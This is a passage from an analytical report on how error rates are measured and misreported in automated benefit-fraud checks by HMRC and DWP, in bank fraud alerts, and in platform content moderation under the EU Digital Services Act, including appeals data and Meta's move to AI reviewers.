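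The pilot ran from March to December 2024 on a random sample of 200,000 claimants. The Home Office returned 4,262 matches. HMRC removed 79 for simple reasons, such as the claimant having died. Experienced staff then checked the payroll records that employers send to HMRC for evidence of continuing UK employment, and removed another 527, or 12% of the original matches. HMRC suspended payments to the remaining 3,656 claimants and wrote to ask for proof that they lived in the UK. It ended the claims of people who did not reply.

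HMRC had planned to staff the rollout with people who had done compliance work on tax credits, an older benefit, but they were not available in time, so it used temporary staff. Checking payroll records takes some judgement, since a company pension or a director's salary can look like a UK job, and HMRC thought the work too complicated for newcomers. At a workshop in May 2025, operational staff, analysts and policy staff moved the check to the end of the process, after the suspension. No senior official was responsible for approving the change, and nobody formally assessed the risk.

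From August to October 2025, HMRC suspended 23,794 claims. It says that staff, not software, made each decision. But with the payroll check gone, staff had little evidence beyond the match, so they could not prevent many mistakes.

### Three success rates and two denominators

HMRC reported that 61% of its pilot enquiries had found an ineligible claimant, while the National Audit Office put the rate at 54%. Both rates count the same 2,245 people, but HMRC divided them by the 3,656 enquiries it opened and the auditors by the 4,183 matches that remained before the payroll check. The auditors' rate for the rollout, also based on matches, was 38%, a fall of 16 percentage points. Taking the payroll cases out of the rollout, to match HMRC's method, gives 49% (9,010 of 18,467), a fall of 12 points from 61%. Comparing HMRC's 61% with the auditors' 38% overstates the fall, at 23 points, because the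 two rates are calculated differently.

If each match counts as a proposal to suspend a claim, the auditors' figures also give the error rates defined earlier:

| | Pilot | First rollout |
|---|---|---|
| Matches investigated | 4,183 | 23,794 |
| Confirmed ineligible | 2,245 | 9,010 |
| Still undecided in April 2026 | 0 | 628 |
| Eligible | 1,938 | 14,156 |
| Eligible, removed before suspension | 527 | 0 |
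| Eligible, payments suspended | 1,411 | 14,156 |
| **Output error rate** | 46% | 59% |
| **Catch rate** | 27% | 0% |
| **Released error rate** | 34% | 59% |

Even in the pilot, 39% of the 3,656 people who lost their payments turned out to be entitled to them. HMRC took the 61% success rate as support for suspending payments immediately, because its other Child Benefit enquiries found fraud or error only half the time.

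The National Audit Office's press notice says that "over 8000" eligible claimants lost payments without warning. That figure seems to leave out 5,327 others whose payments had also stopped before HMRC cleared them through a late payroll check. Including them brings the total to 14,156.

HMRC also revised its public estimate of the error rate. In January 2026 it told Parliament's Treasury Committee that at least 71% of the suspensions had been wrong, and in March it lowered this to about 60%, saying it had underestimated how well the scheme worked. An internal document obtained by The Detail had forecast a success rate of 64%. The error rate was hard to estimate partly because eligible people cleared their names quickly, while HMRC waited longer before closing a claim. By the end of December it had finished 93% of the cases that ended in the claimant's favour but only 10% of the others. Counting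 only the cases finished by then would have put the share of wrong suspensions at about 94%, and early results from any similar scheme will also overstate that share.

The later figures may still change. The Detail reports that claimants in the pilot overturned about 14% of the decisions that had gone against them. In 507 of the rollout's 628 undecided cases, HMRC had found the claimant ineligible and then reopened the enquiry.

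### What the missing check explains

Removing the payroll check explains part of the harm but little of the fall from 54% to 38%. The check determines which matched people lose their payments but not how many of them have really emigrated, and the auditors' calculation includes the people the check removed in both periods.

The simplified check that HMRC brought back at the end of October cleared 5,327 people. That is a reasonable estimate of how many wrong suspensions an early check would have prevented, although it leaves out people who had already proved their eligibility by then. The pilot's stricter version, which identified 27% of eligible claimants, would have prevented about 3,900. Either way, roughly 9,000 to 10,000 eligible families would still have lost their payments, because payroll records contain nothing useful about people who are self-employed or out of work. According to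 The Detail, those people make up most cases. HMRC's decision to suspend payments before making enquiries did more damage than the missing check.

Two other changes could account for the lower success rate. The first was accidental. The pilot looked for absences in the previous 12 months, but the rollout went back five years, which HMRC noticed only after it had started. A longer period will pick up more people who spent a few months abroad and came home long ago. It also picked up claims for children born after the absence. The payroll check cleared 22% of matches in the rollout and 13% in the pilot. This could be because more of the people matched had returned to UK jobs, or because the simplified check was more lenient, which HMRC says it was.

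The second change was deliberate. To speed things up, HMRC let people confirm their eligibility by telephone without sending documents, and it thinks this is why the success rate fell. That is possible, but many people would have had to keep a benefit they weren't entitled to. If 54% of the rollout's matches were ineligible, that would be about 12,800 people. HMRC found 9,010. Even if every undecided case went against the claimant, about 3,100 would be missing, so more than a fifth of the people HMRC cleared would have been ineligible.

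HMRC could test both explanations with records it already has. It could compare success rates for absences in the last 12 months with those for older ones, and request documents from a few hundred randomly chosen people it cleared by telephone. Until it does, the pilot's 54% is also a doubtful benchmark, because it counts people who never answered the letter as ineligible, and some of them may have missed it.

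### Who did the work

According to the National Audit Office, HMRC staff answered more than 22,500 calls about the scheme in the seven months to February 2026, or nearly one for every suspended claim. Nobody has published the average call length, but at 15 minutes each the calls would have taken about 5,600 hours of staff time. HMRC also set up a dedicated telephone team and trained the temporary staff to do the simplified payroll check. The staffing problem that had led HMRC to drop the check proved solvable within a few weeks.

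A rise in calls to HMRC was an early warning. In most weeks up to late September, HMRC handled fewer than nine calls for every 100 open enquiries. In the week of 29 September, it handled 13. HMRC opened about 14,600 more enquiries after that week before stopping at the end of October. The number of complaints, which HMRC counted across all of Child Benefit, did not rise.

Claimants did the larger share of the work. Most of them probably received the longer of two letters, which HMRC sent to people who had travelled to the European Economic Area. In its 14 pages, HMRC asked 73 questions and requested items such as passports, a birth certificate, payslips, and letters from an employer, a school and a doctor. HMRC had not tested the letter or asked its own customer specialists to look at it. If the 8,829 eligible people who had to prove their case spent an average of two hours on it, they spent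 about 17,700 hours in total, three times the estimate for the call handlers. Some will have spent much less after HMRC began accepting answers by telephone. Schools and doctors' surgeries also had to write some of the letters, and no account of the scheme includes that time.

People outside HMRC had to discover the problem. Journalists reported the Northern Ireland cases, MPs passed on constituents' complaints, and an adviser at a benefits charity wrote to HMRC officials to ask whether this kind of check existed. HMRC's only discussion with advice groups had been an online meeting in January 2025, and it kept no minutes. The Treasury Committee later called the approach cavalier, according to *HMRC’s anti-fraud intervention on child benefit* (2026), the Public Accounts Committee's announcement of a separate inquiry.

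By April 2026 HMRC had paid £3,200 in compensation to 51 of the 14,156 eligible claimants, or about £63 each. HMRC points to the low compensation and the low number of complaints as signs that the effect on claimants was limited. But it paid only people who could show financial loss or distress, so claimants already tired of filling in forms had to make another application. HMRC restored and backdated the missing payments, so most families eventually got their money, but it could not tell the auditors how long they had waited. At 2026–27 rates a family with two children gets £44.95 a week, so a six-week suspension would withhold about £270.

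### The 14:1 return and the second rollout

HMRC expected the scheme to save £366 million over five years. With some smaller projects included, it estimated savings of £389 million at a cost of £28 million, which gives the 14:1 return it presented to the rest of government. The Cabinet Office and the Treasury usually expect a return of at least 3:1.

The £28 million covers only HMRC's own spending, not the time of claimants, schools and doctors or the effect on families of going without the money. It also predates the extra calls, retraining and late checks, whose cost HMRC has yet to work out. A manager judged on this ratio has little reason to avoid suspending eligible people, since each one adds only the cost of some letters and perhaps a phone call.

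But adding the missing costs would probably not overturn the financial case. They would have to exceed £100 million to bring the return below 3:1. HMRC assumed in its forecast that it would find 75,000 ineligible claims. If it kept flagging eligible families at the same rate as in the first rollout, it would also flag about 118,000 of them, and the missing costs would have to average around £860 per family to reach £100 million. That is far more than two hours of form-filling would cost a family, even one that had to borrow money in the meantime.

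The savings are harder to estimate than the costs. HMRC puts savings from the first rollout at £60 million, or roughly £6,300 for each ineligible claim. One child's benefit is worth about £1,400 a year, so the estimate must assume that many of these claims would have continued for several years. That is a fair assumption because HMRC rarely rechecks claims before a child turns 16, but the total depends heavily on it. Even if the savings were much lower, the scheme stopped thousands of payments that HMRC's earlier methods had missed.

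HMRC also argued that checking a few people is better than asking everyone to reconfirm their eligibility regularly. Checking a few clearly takes fewer hours in total. If 6.9 million families each spent ten minutes reconfirming, that would take 1.15 million hours, many times what claimants can have spent dealing with the first rollout. But those families would not have had their payments suspended.

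The second rollout, which began in March 2026, fixes most of what went wrong. Claimants have a month to reply before HMRC suspends anything, and those who miss that deadline get a further month before it decides. HMRC again does the payroll check first. It has added ferry and rail records and removed people who travelled from Northern Ireland to Ireland. It has also cut the first form to six or seven pages, no longer asks for letters from schools and doctors, and lets people send evidence online. A separate team initially checked the handling of every case.

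It was also much smaller. HMRC started with 50 new enquiries a week and moved to 100 in late April. In the busiest week of the first rollout, it had opened 5,240, about a year's worth at the new rate. HMRC says the long-term savings will stay broadly the same because it will increase the number of enquiries again. It will be clear how well the new design works only when that happens and experienced staff are scarce again. The one-month deadline may also be tight, since one adviser told HMRC that its letters can take weeks to arrive.

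### A trained model for benefit advances

The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), which runs most other UK benefits, uses machine learning more narrowly, to screen requests for advances on Universal Credit, the main benefit for people who are out of work or on low incomes. Claimants can ask for an advance to cover their bills before their first payment arrives. A classifier estimates the probability that each request is fraudulent and sends the riskiest ones to staff, who look at the evidence and approve or decline the payment.

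The procedure avoids some of the problems with automation bias described earlier. According to *Universal Credit Advances Model*, the Department for Work and Pensions' entry in the government's register of algorithms, staff do not see the risk score and do not know that a model sent them the case. They also receive a sample of requests that the model did not flag. A false flag therefore takes up a reviewer's time and usually causes a short wait. Among requests that the model flagged and staff then approved, the median delay was one day. The previous process required every claimant to attend an appointment in person before getting an advance.

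DWP says that the model is about three times as effective at finding fraud as random selection. Its fairness assessment, also titled *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), gives the exact figure as 2.9 and explains the comparison. DWP combines random samples of high-risk and low-risk requests "in equal proportions", and compares the fraud rate among flagged requests with the rate in the combined sample. As described, this cannot produce 2.9. If *h* is the share of high-risk requests that are fraudulent and *l* the share of low-risk ones, the combined sample has a fraud rate of (*h* + *l*)/2. Dividing *h* by that gives

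2*h* / (*h* + *l*)

which is never more than 2, even if the model misses no fraud at all. DWP presumably weights the samples to match the real mix of requests, but it doesn't say so.

DWP also does not publish the share of flagged requests that turn out to be fraudulent, which is needed to estimate false positives, but a rough upper limit on that share can be worked out. DWP estimates that fraud and error on advances in 2024–25 came to between nothing and £60 million out of £800 million, or at most 7.5%. If the rate by number of requests matches the rate by value, and the comparison group is representative, then at most 22% of flagged requests were fraudulent. At least three in four flagged requests would then have come from people who had done nothing wrong.

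The savings are small. In *DWP Public Accounts Committee Hearing*, a letter from DWP's most senior official, Schofield (2025) reports that the model directly saved less than £5 million in three years by identifying about 7,000 requests that staff then rejected. At the 22% ceiling, staff would have reviewed about 32,000 flagged requests, some 25,000 of them legitimate. When the trade press asked whether the savings exceeded the cost, DWP would not say, according to Trendall (2026) in *What is the cost of DWP’s UC anti-fraud algorithm?* The same article quotes a researcher at the Public Law Project, a legal charity, who questions whether the tool is proportionate given such a small gain.

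DWP replies that its controls as a whole prevent far more fraud than the model catches directly. Auditors had estimated losses of roughly £100 million to £150 million over 18 months before the controls came in. The later estimate is much lower, but the two use different definitions, and Schofield acknowledges that DWP has no random checks designed to measure fraud in advances. It infers the level from wider statistics. The model also works alongside other controls, so the fall cannot show how much the model contributed.

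### Whom the model flags

DWP's fairness assessment compares groups on how often the model flags their requests and how often staff then refuse the flagged requests. A figure of 2 means twice as often as in the comparison group.

| Group | Comparison group | Flagged | Refused after a flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 16–24 | Aged 35–44 | 1.67 | 1.21 |
| Aged 55–65 | Aged 35–44 | 2.80 | 0.58 |
| Non-UK nationals | UK nationals | 2.27 | 0.97 |
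| Reported an illness | Reported none | 0.37 | 0.55 |

Younger claimants are flagged more often, but their flags are also more often right, so DWP treats the result as acceptable. For people aged 55 to 65, flags are more common and less accurate. Whatever the true fraud rate, a request from someone in that group is at least 2.8 times as likely to be wrongly flagged as one from someone aged 35 to 44. DWP concedes that the model performs less well than it would expect for these ages and has promised to retrain it. The figures for people over 66 look even worse, with 49 times as many flags, but they are based on 0.1% of the requests.

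Flags on non-UK nationals are about as accurate as flags on UK nationals, which is what DWP would expect if more fraudulent requests came in under non-UK identities, including false ones. But non-UK nationals are flagged more than twice as often, so legitimate claimants among them also wait more than twice as often. Which of these facts should matter more depends on who should bear the burden of catching fraud. The accuracy measure also depends on staff decisions being correct. If reviewers were quicker to refuse foreign applicants, the model's flags on them would look more accurate than they were.

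IMA's *DWP's fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit* (2026) reports a separate inquiry by the body that protects the rights of European citizens who stayed in the UK after Brexit. The body closed the inquiry in August after DWP showed it evidence that the model does not use nationality or anything similar as a risk factor. The evidence is classified, so outsiders cannot assess it. A model that leaves out nationality can still rely on other details that vary with it. DWP could not test for bias by race, sex or disability because too few of the people it flagged had answered the optional questions.

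Trendall reported in April that details of the retraining would appear in an effectiveness assessment. DWP sent that assessment to Parliament in July, as recorded in the Public Accounts Committee's *Letter from the Permanent Secretary at the Department for Work and Pensions* (2026). To judge the retrained model from the letter, readers would need the number of requests flagged and the share of them refused, by group. Another ratio to a random sample would leave the false positives as hard to count as before.

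DWP is now testing a model on a larger task. In November 2026, IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026) reported a trial of AI that picks existing Universal Credit claims for review, with staff making all the decisions. The previous month, an MP had asked how many claims AI models had referred for investigation and how many referrals proved correct. In UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026), DWP answered that it does not use AI "to refer claims directly for fraud investigation" and gave no numbers. That answer is consistent with both models if a review does not count as an investigation, though a claimant who has to send in documents may not see the difference.

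A review of an existing claim can be much harder on people than a one-day wait, so false positives matter more in the trial than in the advances model. DWP could count the trial's false positives by adding a control sample like the one it uses for advances, and could record how long each review takes the claimant.

### Blocked payments and frozen accounts

Banks face the same problem at a much larger scale and with a much lower rate of fraud. Their software scores each payment as the customer makes it, usually with a mix of fixed rules and machine learning. The bank then lets the payment through, asks the customer to confirm it, or blocks it.

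Because nearly all payments are genuine, even accurate software produces mostly false alarms. Suppose a bank handles a million payments, of which 500 are fraudulent. Its software blocks 400 of those and only 0.4% of the genuine ones. That is about 4,000 genuine payments, so 91% of the blocks are wrong. The bank could truthfully publish a false positive rate of 0.4% or of 91%, just as HMRC could report 61% or 54%. The 0.4% figure is the chance that a genuine payment is blocked, while the 91% figure describes how much of the work on alerts goes on people who did nothing wrong.

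Most of these alerts are easy to clear, so the average time per alert can hide the serious cases. Suppose that 95% of the 4,000 customers reply to a text message, which takes a minute, while the bank freezes the accounts of the other 5%, who can't pay their rent and each spend five hours on calls and paperwork. The first group loses about 63 hours in total and the second loses 1,000. The median time to clear an alert is still one minute, so a bank that reports only the median would leave out the time lost by the 200 customers whose accounts it froze.

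A customer's reply to a fraud alert doesn't reliably show whether the alert was right. Someone whom a fraudster has persuaded to move their savings will often confirm that the payment is genuine, so the bank may close a correct alert as false. A customer who gives up and pays with a different card leaves no record that the block was a mistake. To estimate the true rates of correct and false alerts, an investigator needs to follow up a random sample of both confirmed and abandoned payments some weeks later, when scam victims will usually know they were deceived.

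Frozen accounts are harder to correct because the customer may not learn the reason. In the UK, a bank that has reported a suspicion of money laundering can commit an offence by telling the customer about the report. The cleaner in the earlier example could show her payslips once she knew that the agency had the wrong income, but a customer whose salary is stuck in a frozen account may have to guess which transaction to explain. The share of complaints that an ombudsman upholds, like the reversal rate on appeal, is not an error rate for the software. To measure the cleanup work, a regulator would need each bank to report how many accounts it froze, how many it later released without finding anything wrong, and how long those customers waited, including the tenth who waited longest.

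## Content moderation: what appeals reveal about wrong removals

A bank can ask a customer about a suspicious payment before acting on it, but an online platform usually removes a suspicious post and waits to see whether the user objects. When software does this without human review, nobody can catch a mistake before it takes effect, so almost all correction happens on appeal. Appeals leave good records, but an error rate can't be read directly from them.

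Most moderation software consists of trained classifiers, which large language models have recently begun to supplement. The volume of decisions is far larger than in benefits. In the second half of 2025, the eight largest social media platforms in the EU sent 630 million records of moderation decisions to a public database, according to Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026), in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*.

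### From the classifier to an outside dispute body

Suppose a nurse posts a photograph of a healing wound for trainees. A classifier trained on posts that people have labelled gives the post a score for graphic violence. If the score is above, say, 0.95, the software removes the post. If it is between 0.7 and 0.95, the post goes to a queue for human review. If it is below 0.7, the post stays up unless another user reports it.

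The threshold for automatic removal affects both how many posts people must review and how many harmless posts are removed. If 1,000 posts score above 0.95 and 30 of them are harmless, 3% of the automatic removals are wrong. Lowering the threshold to 0.9 might remove another 500 posts, including 100 harmless ones. The software would then catch 400 more harmful posts and reviewers would have 500 fewer cases, but almost 9% of the automatic removals would be wrong.

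The people who work through the queue are often contractors. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, has paid firms such as Accenture to supply them, according to Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026), and long used the company Sama for moderation in Africa.

Under the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), the platform must give the nurse its reasons and at least six months to complain to it free of charge. At Meta, human reviewers usually handle these appeals, according to ifeng (2026), a Chinese news site summarising the *Financial Times*. If the complaint fails, she can go to an independent dispute body or to court. One such body, Appeals Centre Europe, covers Facebook, Instagram, Pinterest, Threads, TikTok and YouTube. Someone who reports a harmful post can use the same route if the platform leaves it up.

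Like the cleaner who was refused food benefit, the nurse has to start each of these steps herself, unpaid. If she doesn't, the removal counts as correct.

### What the published measures count

Prevalence is the estimated share of views that go to posts that break the rules. The platform draws a random sample of views and has the posts in it labelled. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) puts the prevalence of nudity and sexual activity on Facebook at 0.07% to 0.08% in the second quarter of 2026. Prevalence measures what the platform missed but not what it wrongly removed, because a removed post gets no views and so cannot turn up in the sample.

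Prevalence also depends on who labels the sample. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) attributes several increases largely to better reviewer training and a new review process, which changed how reviewers labelled posts. Meta has since started using AI to help with the measurement, according to its *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026). If the measurement and enforcement models make the same mistakes in applying a rule, both will appear more accurate than they are.

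Platforms also publish how much of the moderation work software does. Social Media Today reports that TikTok removed about 104 million uploads in the EU in the first half of 2026, 94.1% of them by automated means without human review. Meta publishes a "proactive rate", the share of the violating content it acted on that it found before anyone reported it. These figures describe how the work is divided between software and people, so TikTok's percentage would rise if its software removed more innocent posts.

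The appeal rate is the share of removals that users contest, and the reversal rate is the share of contested decisions that the platform overturns. Meta also publishes how much content it restores, but its *Community Standards Enforcement Report* notes that this includes posts restored without an appeal or because circumstances had changed.

Precision, the share of removals that were right, is the most direct measure of wrong removals. Platforms typically estimate it by having experts re-decide a random sample, according to *Accounting for Trust and Safety* (Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison, 2026), a theoretical paper by three Meta employees. A precision of 91% means that 9% of removals were wrong under the platform's own rules.

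### One million removals

Suppose a platform removes 1,000,000 posts. Users appeal 50,000 of the removals (5%), and the platform reverses 20,000 of those (40%). The reversals show that 2% of all removals were wrong. Applying the 40% rate to every removal would give 400,000 wrong removals, twenty times as many.

Neither is the true rate, because the platform rechecks only the removals that users choose to appeal. This is a case of verification bias. If the platform decides each appeal correctly, every row below is consistent with 20,000 successful and 30,000 unsuccessful appeals.

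| Wrong removals | Share of wrong removals appealed | Share of correct removals appealed |
|---|---|---|
| 20,000 (2%) | 100% | 3.1% |
| 90,000 (9%) | 22% | 3.3% |
| 400,000 (40%) | 5% | 5% |
| 600,000 (60%) | 3.3% | 7.5% |

The 2% figure is right only if every wronged user appealed, and the 40% figure only if users who broke the rules were as likely to appeal as those who didn't. Most people who know they posted something forbidden have less reason to appeal, so the true rate is usually between the two. But the true number can exceed 400,000 if spammers automate their appeals while ordinary users give up, as in the last row.

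Reversals on appeal set a minimum for the number of wrong removals. Agarwal and colleagues point out that the usual objection to complaint data, that complainers are unrepresentative, matters only if someone uses the data as an estimate. Some wronged users never appeal, so the true number can be higher than the minimum but not lower. If a platform has promised that no more than 1.5% of its removals will be wrong, 20,000 reversals out of a million removals, or 2%, show that it broke the promise, without any sampling.

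Some reversals aren't admissions of error, though, because the platform may have restored the post out of goodwill or after the user supplied new evidence. In this example the finding holds unless more than a quarter of the reversals were of that kind, since excluding a quarter leaves 15,000, exactly 1.5% of the million removals. The analyst also has to match each reversal to a removal in the same million, because counting all the reversals that arrive in the same six months can include reversals of older removals and produce a false alarm.

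Failing this test shows that a platform wrongly removes too many posts, but passing it doesn't show that wrong removals are rare. A platform can pass by rejecting valid appeals, and if it lets users appeal only 1% of removals, it can never exceed a 1.5% limit. Agarwal and colleagues therefore want platforms to report such results as uninformative rather than clean. They also suggest a similar test for violating posts left up. If a platform removes 1,000,000 posts and later concedes, after user reports, that it missed another 140,000, it found at most 1,000,000 of 1,140,000 violating posts, or about 88%.

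### Error rates under the Digital Services Act

The DSA requires platforms to publish indicators of how accurate their automated tools are. The first reports to use a common template cover the second half of 2025. Trujillo and colleagues collected the overall figures. Recall is the share of violating posts that the tools find, and accuracy is the share of all their decisions that are right, including decisions to leave a post alone.

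| Platform | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 100.0% | 96.0% | 52.0% |
| Instagram | 100.0% | 97.0% | 73.0% |
| LinkedIn | 99.0% | 98.0% | 87.0% |
| Pinterest | 92.0% | 96.0% | 93.0% |
| Snapchat | 84.0% | 94.0% | 95.0% |
| TikTok | 91.8% | 97.6% | 93.8% |
| X | 98.8% | 99.8% | 98.7% |
| YouTube, user content | 98.9% | 86.4% | 0.15% |
| YouTube, ads | 97.7% | 96.3% | 100.0% |

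Facebook's moderation software can have a perfect accuracy score and still miss nearly half of the posts that break the rules. If 1,000 posts in 10 million break the rules, software with Facebook's precision and recall finds 520, misses 480 and wrongly removes about 22. That is roughly 500 mistakes in 10 million decisions, or accuracy above 99.99%. Almost any tool would score well on this measure, because almost all posts follow the rules.

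Snapchat's figures cannot all describe the same set of decisions. With precision *P* and recall *R*, accuracy is lowest when the set contains no posts that the software correctly left alone, and even then it equals

1 / (1/*P* + 1/*R* − 1)

Snapchat's minimum accuracy is 89.6%, well above the 84% it reported. Snapchat may have averaged results across countries, or used different samples for different measures. TikTok's accuracy is only just above its minimum of 91.7%, so its sample can have contained hardly any posts that were rightly left up, while Facebook's must have contained a vast number. Ranking TikTok and Facebook by accuracy would mostly compare how they drew their samples.

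The law does not define accuracy. According to Agarwal and colleagues, a platform could calculate it from a fresh review of sampled decisions or from the outcome of complaints. Under the second method, every removal that nobody contests counts as correct, and rejecting more complaints raises the score. The platform in the earlier example would score 98%. TikTok (2023) said it considered appeal outcomes the relevant measure of its automation. The law also does not require platforms to set an accuracy target in advance, so a platform that publishes a poor figure has not broken a commitment.

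Platforms also broke the figures down differently. The template calls for results by language, but Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube gave them by country, X covered seven languages, and Pinterest gave no breakdown. The numbers in the reports don't yet match those in the European Commission's database, although the Commission says the common template makes it easy to compare the volume of moderation decisions across platforms. YouTube reported taking about 30 million actions against user content on its own initiative, but only 170,000 appear in the database. TikTok reported 259 million, and the database has 169 million.

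### Forty-five million complaints

Platforms that disclosed the outcomes of internal complaints reversed their original decisions in 39.1% of the 45.3 million they resolved in the second half of 2025, according to *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers*, an analysis of official data published on a personal website. Google Search received another 17.8 million complaints but did not disclose the outcomes. Reversal rates ranged from 9.6% at YouTube to 93.5% at the online shop SHEIN. A shop may well restore a listing once the seller sends in missing paperwork, in which case a high reversal rate is weak evidence that the removals were mistakes.

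Combining these complaints with the actions that platforms took on their own initiative gives real versions of the invented example:

| | Actions (millions) | Complaints decided (millions) | Reversed | Reversals per 100 actions | Stated wrong removals per 100 automated removals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TikTok | 258.7 | 15.4 | 46.2% | 2.8 | 2.4 |
| Facebook and Instagram | 227.7 | 15.3 | 36% | 2.4 | 4 and 3 |
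| YouTube, including ads | 78.2 | 7.0 | 9.6% | 0.9 | 13.7 (ads 3.7) |
| Snapchat | 19.8 | 0.13 | 11.8% | 0.1 | 6 |

At TikTok the minimum is higher than the stated rate. That does not prove the stated rate wrong, because the complaints also cover decisions made by people, earlier removals, and posts that TikTok left up after a report. Agarwal and colleagues say the most likely explanation for such a result is a mismatch between the two populations. But TikTok's worldwide figures also suggest a higher rate. It removed 175.3 million videos in the last quarter of 2025 and reinstated 8.4 million, or 4.8%, according to Business Cafe's *TikTok releases Q4 2025 Community Guidelines Enforcement Report*. The share of all TikTok's removals that are wrong is therefore probably at least twice 2.4%.

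YouTube reports that nearly 14% of its automated removals of user content are wrong, yet it reversed fewer than 1% of its actions. Its users may appeal less than those on other platforms, or its reviewers may be stricter. YouTube also suspended 1.5 million users or accounts from complaining because of "manifestly unfounded" complaints, nearly all such suspensions by large platforms. The suspensions may have kept out many baseless complaints, but they probably also discouraged some people with good cases.

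If each complaint to TikTok took a reviewer two minutes, reviewers would have spent about 514,000 hours in six months, roughly the working time of 570 people. If each took the user five minutes to write, users spent about 1.3 million hours. The two- and five-minute figures are guesses, but even at three minutes per complaint, users would have spent more time than reviewers.

### Decisions by outside dispute bodies

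Very few users take a complaint to an out-of-court dispute body. Large platforms recorded 14,989 such disputes in the second half of 2025, about one for every 3,000 complaints decided. Of the 7,770 that reached a decision, 85.5% went against the platform. A dispute body can find for the user when the platform sends no evidence, so the platform was not necessarily wrong in all of those cases.

Appeals Centre Europe, which started with a grant from the trust behind Meta's Oversight Board, overturned the platform in more than three-quarters of its first 1,500 or so decisions, according to the Irish broadcaster RTÉ. About two-thirds of those reversals were "default decisions", which the centre made without seeing the content. When it could examine the content, it disagreed with the platform about half the time. The centre reports that this share was 59% in the year to March 2026. The European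 Commission's figure for all cases closed by such bodies in the first half of 2025 is 52%.

The 59% reversal rate covers only people who had already lost one appeal and were determined enough to try again. It is good evidence that the platforms' internal reviews uphold a fair number of wrong decisions, and that reversal counts therefore understate the mistakes. The rate can't be applied to the other 99.9% of complaints.

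A ruling may also change nothing, because dispute bodies cannot bind the platforms. In cases about harmful posts left up, Appeals Centre Europe knew of only a "handful" in which platforms had carried out its decision, according to RTÉ. It had disagreed with leaving the post up in 70% of the hate speech cases it reviewed.

### Meta's estimate and its change of policy

In January 2025 Meta said it was removing too much. According to its *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025), Meta took down millions of pieces of content a day in December 2024, and one or two in every ten of those actions may have been mistakes. The estimate excluded actions against large-scale spam. Meta kept scanning for illegal and serious violations, but for milder ones it began to rely more on users to report posts before it acted. The digital rights group EFF noted at the time that Meta also promised to add staff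 to review appeals.

Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025) reported that weekly enforcement mistakes in the United States had fallen by more than 75%. Part of the fall must come from removing less, since a platform that halves its removals halves its mistakes even if its software gets no better. Between the first quarters of 2024 and 2025, Meta's removals for hateful conduct fell from 7.4 million to 3.4 million, and those for bullying and harassment from 7.9 million to 5.1 million, according to EMARKETER's *Meta’s content moderation pullback cuts takedown errors, removals*.

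The error rate has fallen less than the number of errors. Meta reported that more than 90% of its removals on Facebook and more than 87% on Instagram were correct in the third quarter of 2025. By the end of June 2026, the averages were about 91% and 92%, so Instagram improved clearly and Facebook hardly at all. In the 2025 quarter, Meta wrongly removed more than 36.5 million items on Facebook and 16.2 million on Instagram, according to Nightingale's *Meta touts reduction in policy enforcement 'mistakes'*. Together, that is about 570,000 a day. Meta also described these mistakes as less than 0.1% of all content posted, which is true but mostly reflects how many posts nobody objects to.

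Meta published two error rates for Instagram for roughly the same period, up to 13% worldwide and 3% for automated tools in its DSA report. Both could be right if the tools are more accurate in Europe or if human reviewers make most of the mistakes. The rates could also have been calculated differently. Quarterly averages also hide short failures. In late 2025, a bug more than doubled the number of wrong removals for what Meta called a very brief period, and anyone affected had to go through the normal appeals process.

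### Banned accounts

These precision figures cover content, not accounts, and a wrong ban does far more damage than a wrong removal. In the summer of 2025, many Facebook and Instagram users said Meta had banned them by mistake, some over alleged child sexual exploitation. Meta admitted a technical error affecting Facebook groups but denied a wider problem. It has not published the number of mistaken bans, and the complaints in the press and on petitions can show only that some happened.

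Appeals are least informative about account bans. A banned user may lose the messages and photographs that would help prove the case. The ban may rest on years of activity, so a dispute body needs much more material to review it than to review one post. By the end of March 2026, Appeals Centre Europe had received enough evidence to assess fewer than 150 account suspensions fully, according to Courthouse News, and had issued more than 7,000 default decisions in users' favour, which did not establish whether the bans were right.

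Trujillo and colleagues found that more than 75% of the decisions Meta's platforms sent to the EU database concern accounts. Many of these accounts are presumably fake, and their owners rarely have a good case, so including them in an average would hide a high error rate among real people. Meta could measure that rate by randomly selecting a few hundred bans made in the summer of 2025 on accounts more than a year old and having reviewers decide them again from the full record.

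The Oversight Board, which Meta created to review its moderation, agreed for the first time in the second half of 2025 to examine how Meta disables accounts, according to Meta's *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board*.

### Fewer moderators and more language models

In March 2026 Meta said it would cut back on outside moderation firms and rely on more advanced AI. By June, language models had taken over about half of the review requests that used to go to people, according to The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast*, which cites the *Financial Times*. Meta aims to pass 90% for some types of content by the end of the year. The headline of Hutchinson (2026), *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI*, suggests a broader goal.

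Meta trained the models that are replacing its human reviewers partly on those reviewers' past decisions in appeals, according to heise's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers*. Those decisions are useful training data because they concern posts on which the software had already made mistakes. But they include only posts whose owners appealed, so the models learn little from mistakes that people didn't contest.

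In November, Meta employees told the *Guardian* that some review teams had lost half or two-thirds of their staff (quoted in Heer, 2026, *Meta Insiders Concerned Over A.I. Content Moderation Push*). Employees said the AI struggles with nuance, particularly outside English, and that wronged users now find it harder to get a mistake fixed (Dupré, 2026, *Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*). One employee tried to raise a problem with other teams and found that they no longer existed. Zotali (2026), in *Meta*, an article for HuffPost Greece, lists mass removals of accounts among the staff's warnings. Like the VA employees' statements, these can't establish how often the software fails, but they are stronger evidence about the appeals process, which the employees see directly.

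TikTok had 3,738 moderators covering the EU in the first half of 2026, down 41% from the 6,354 it reported in October 2024. It added 64 in the latest half-year, so the cuts may have stopped. TikTok claimed 99.1% accuracy for its automated moderation in the second half of 2024, according to Social Media Today, and reported 97.6% precision a year later. The lower figure may reflect a change in method, and TikTok's total for late 2025 included comments for the first time.

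### The case for automation

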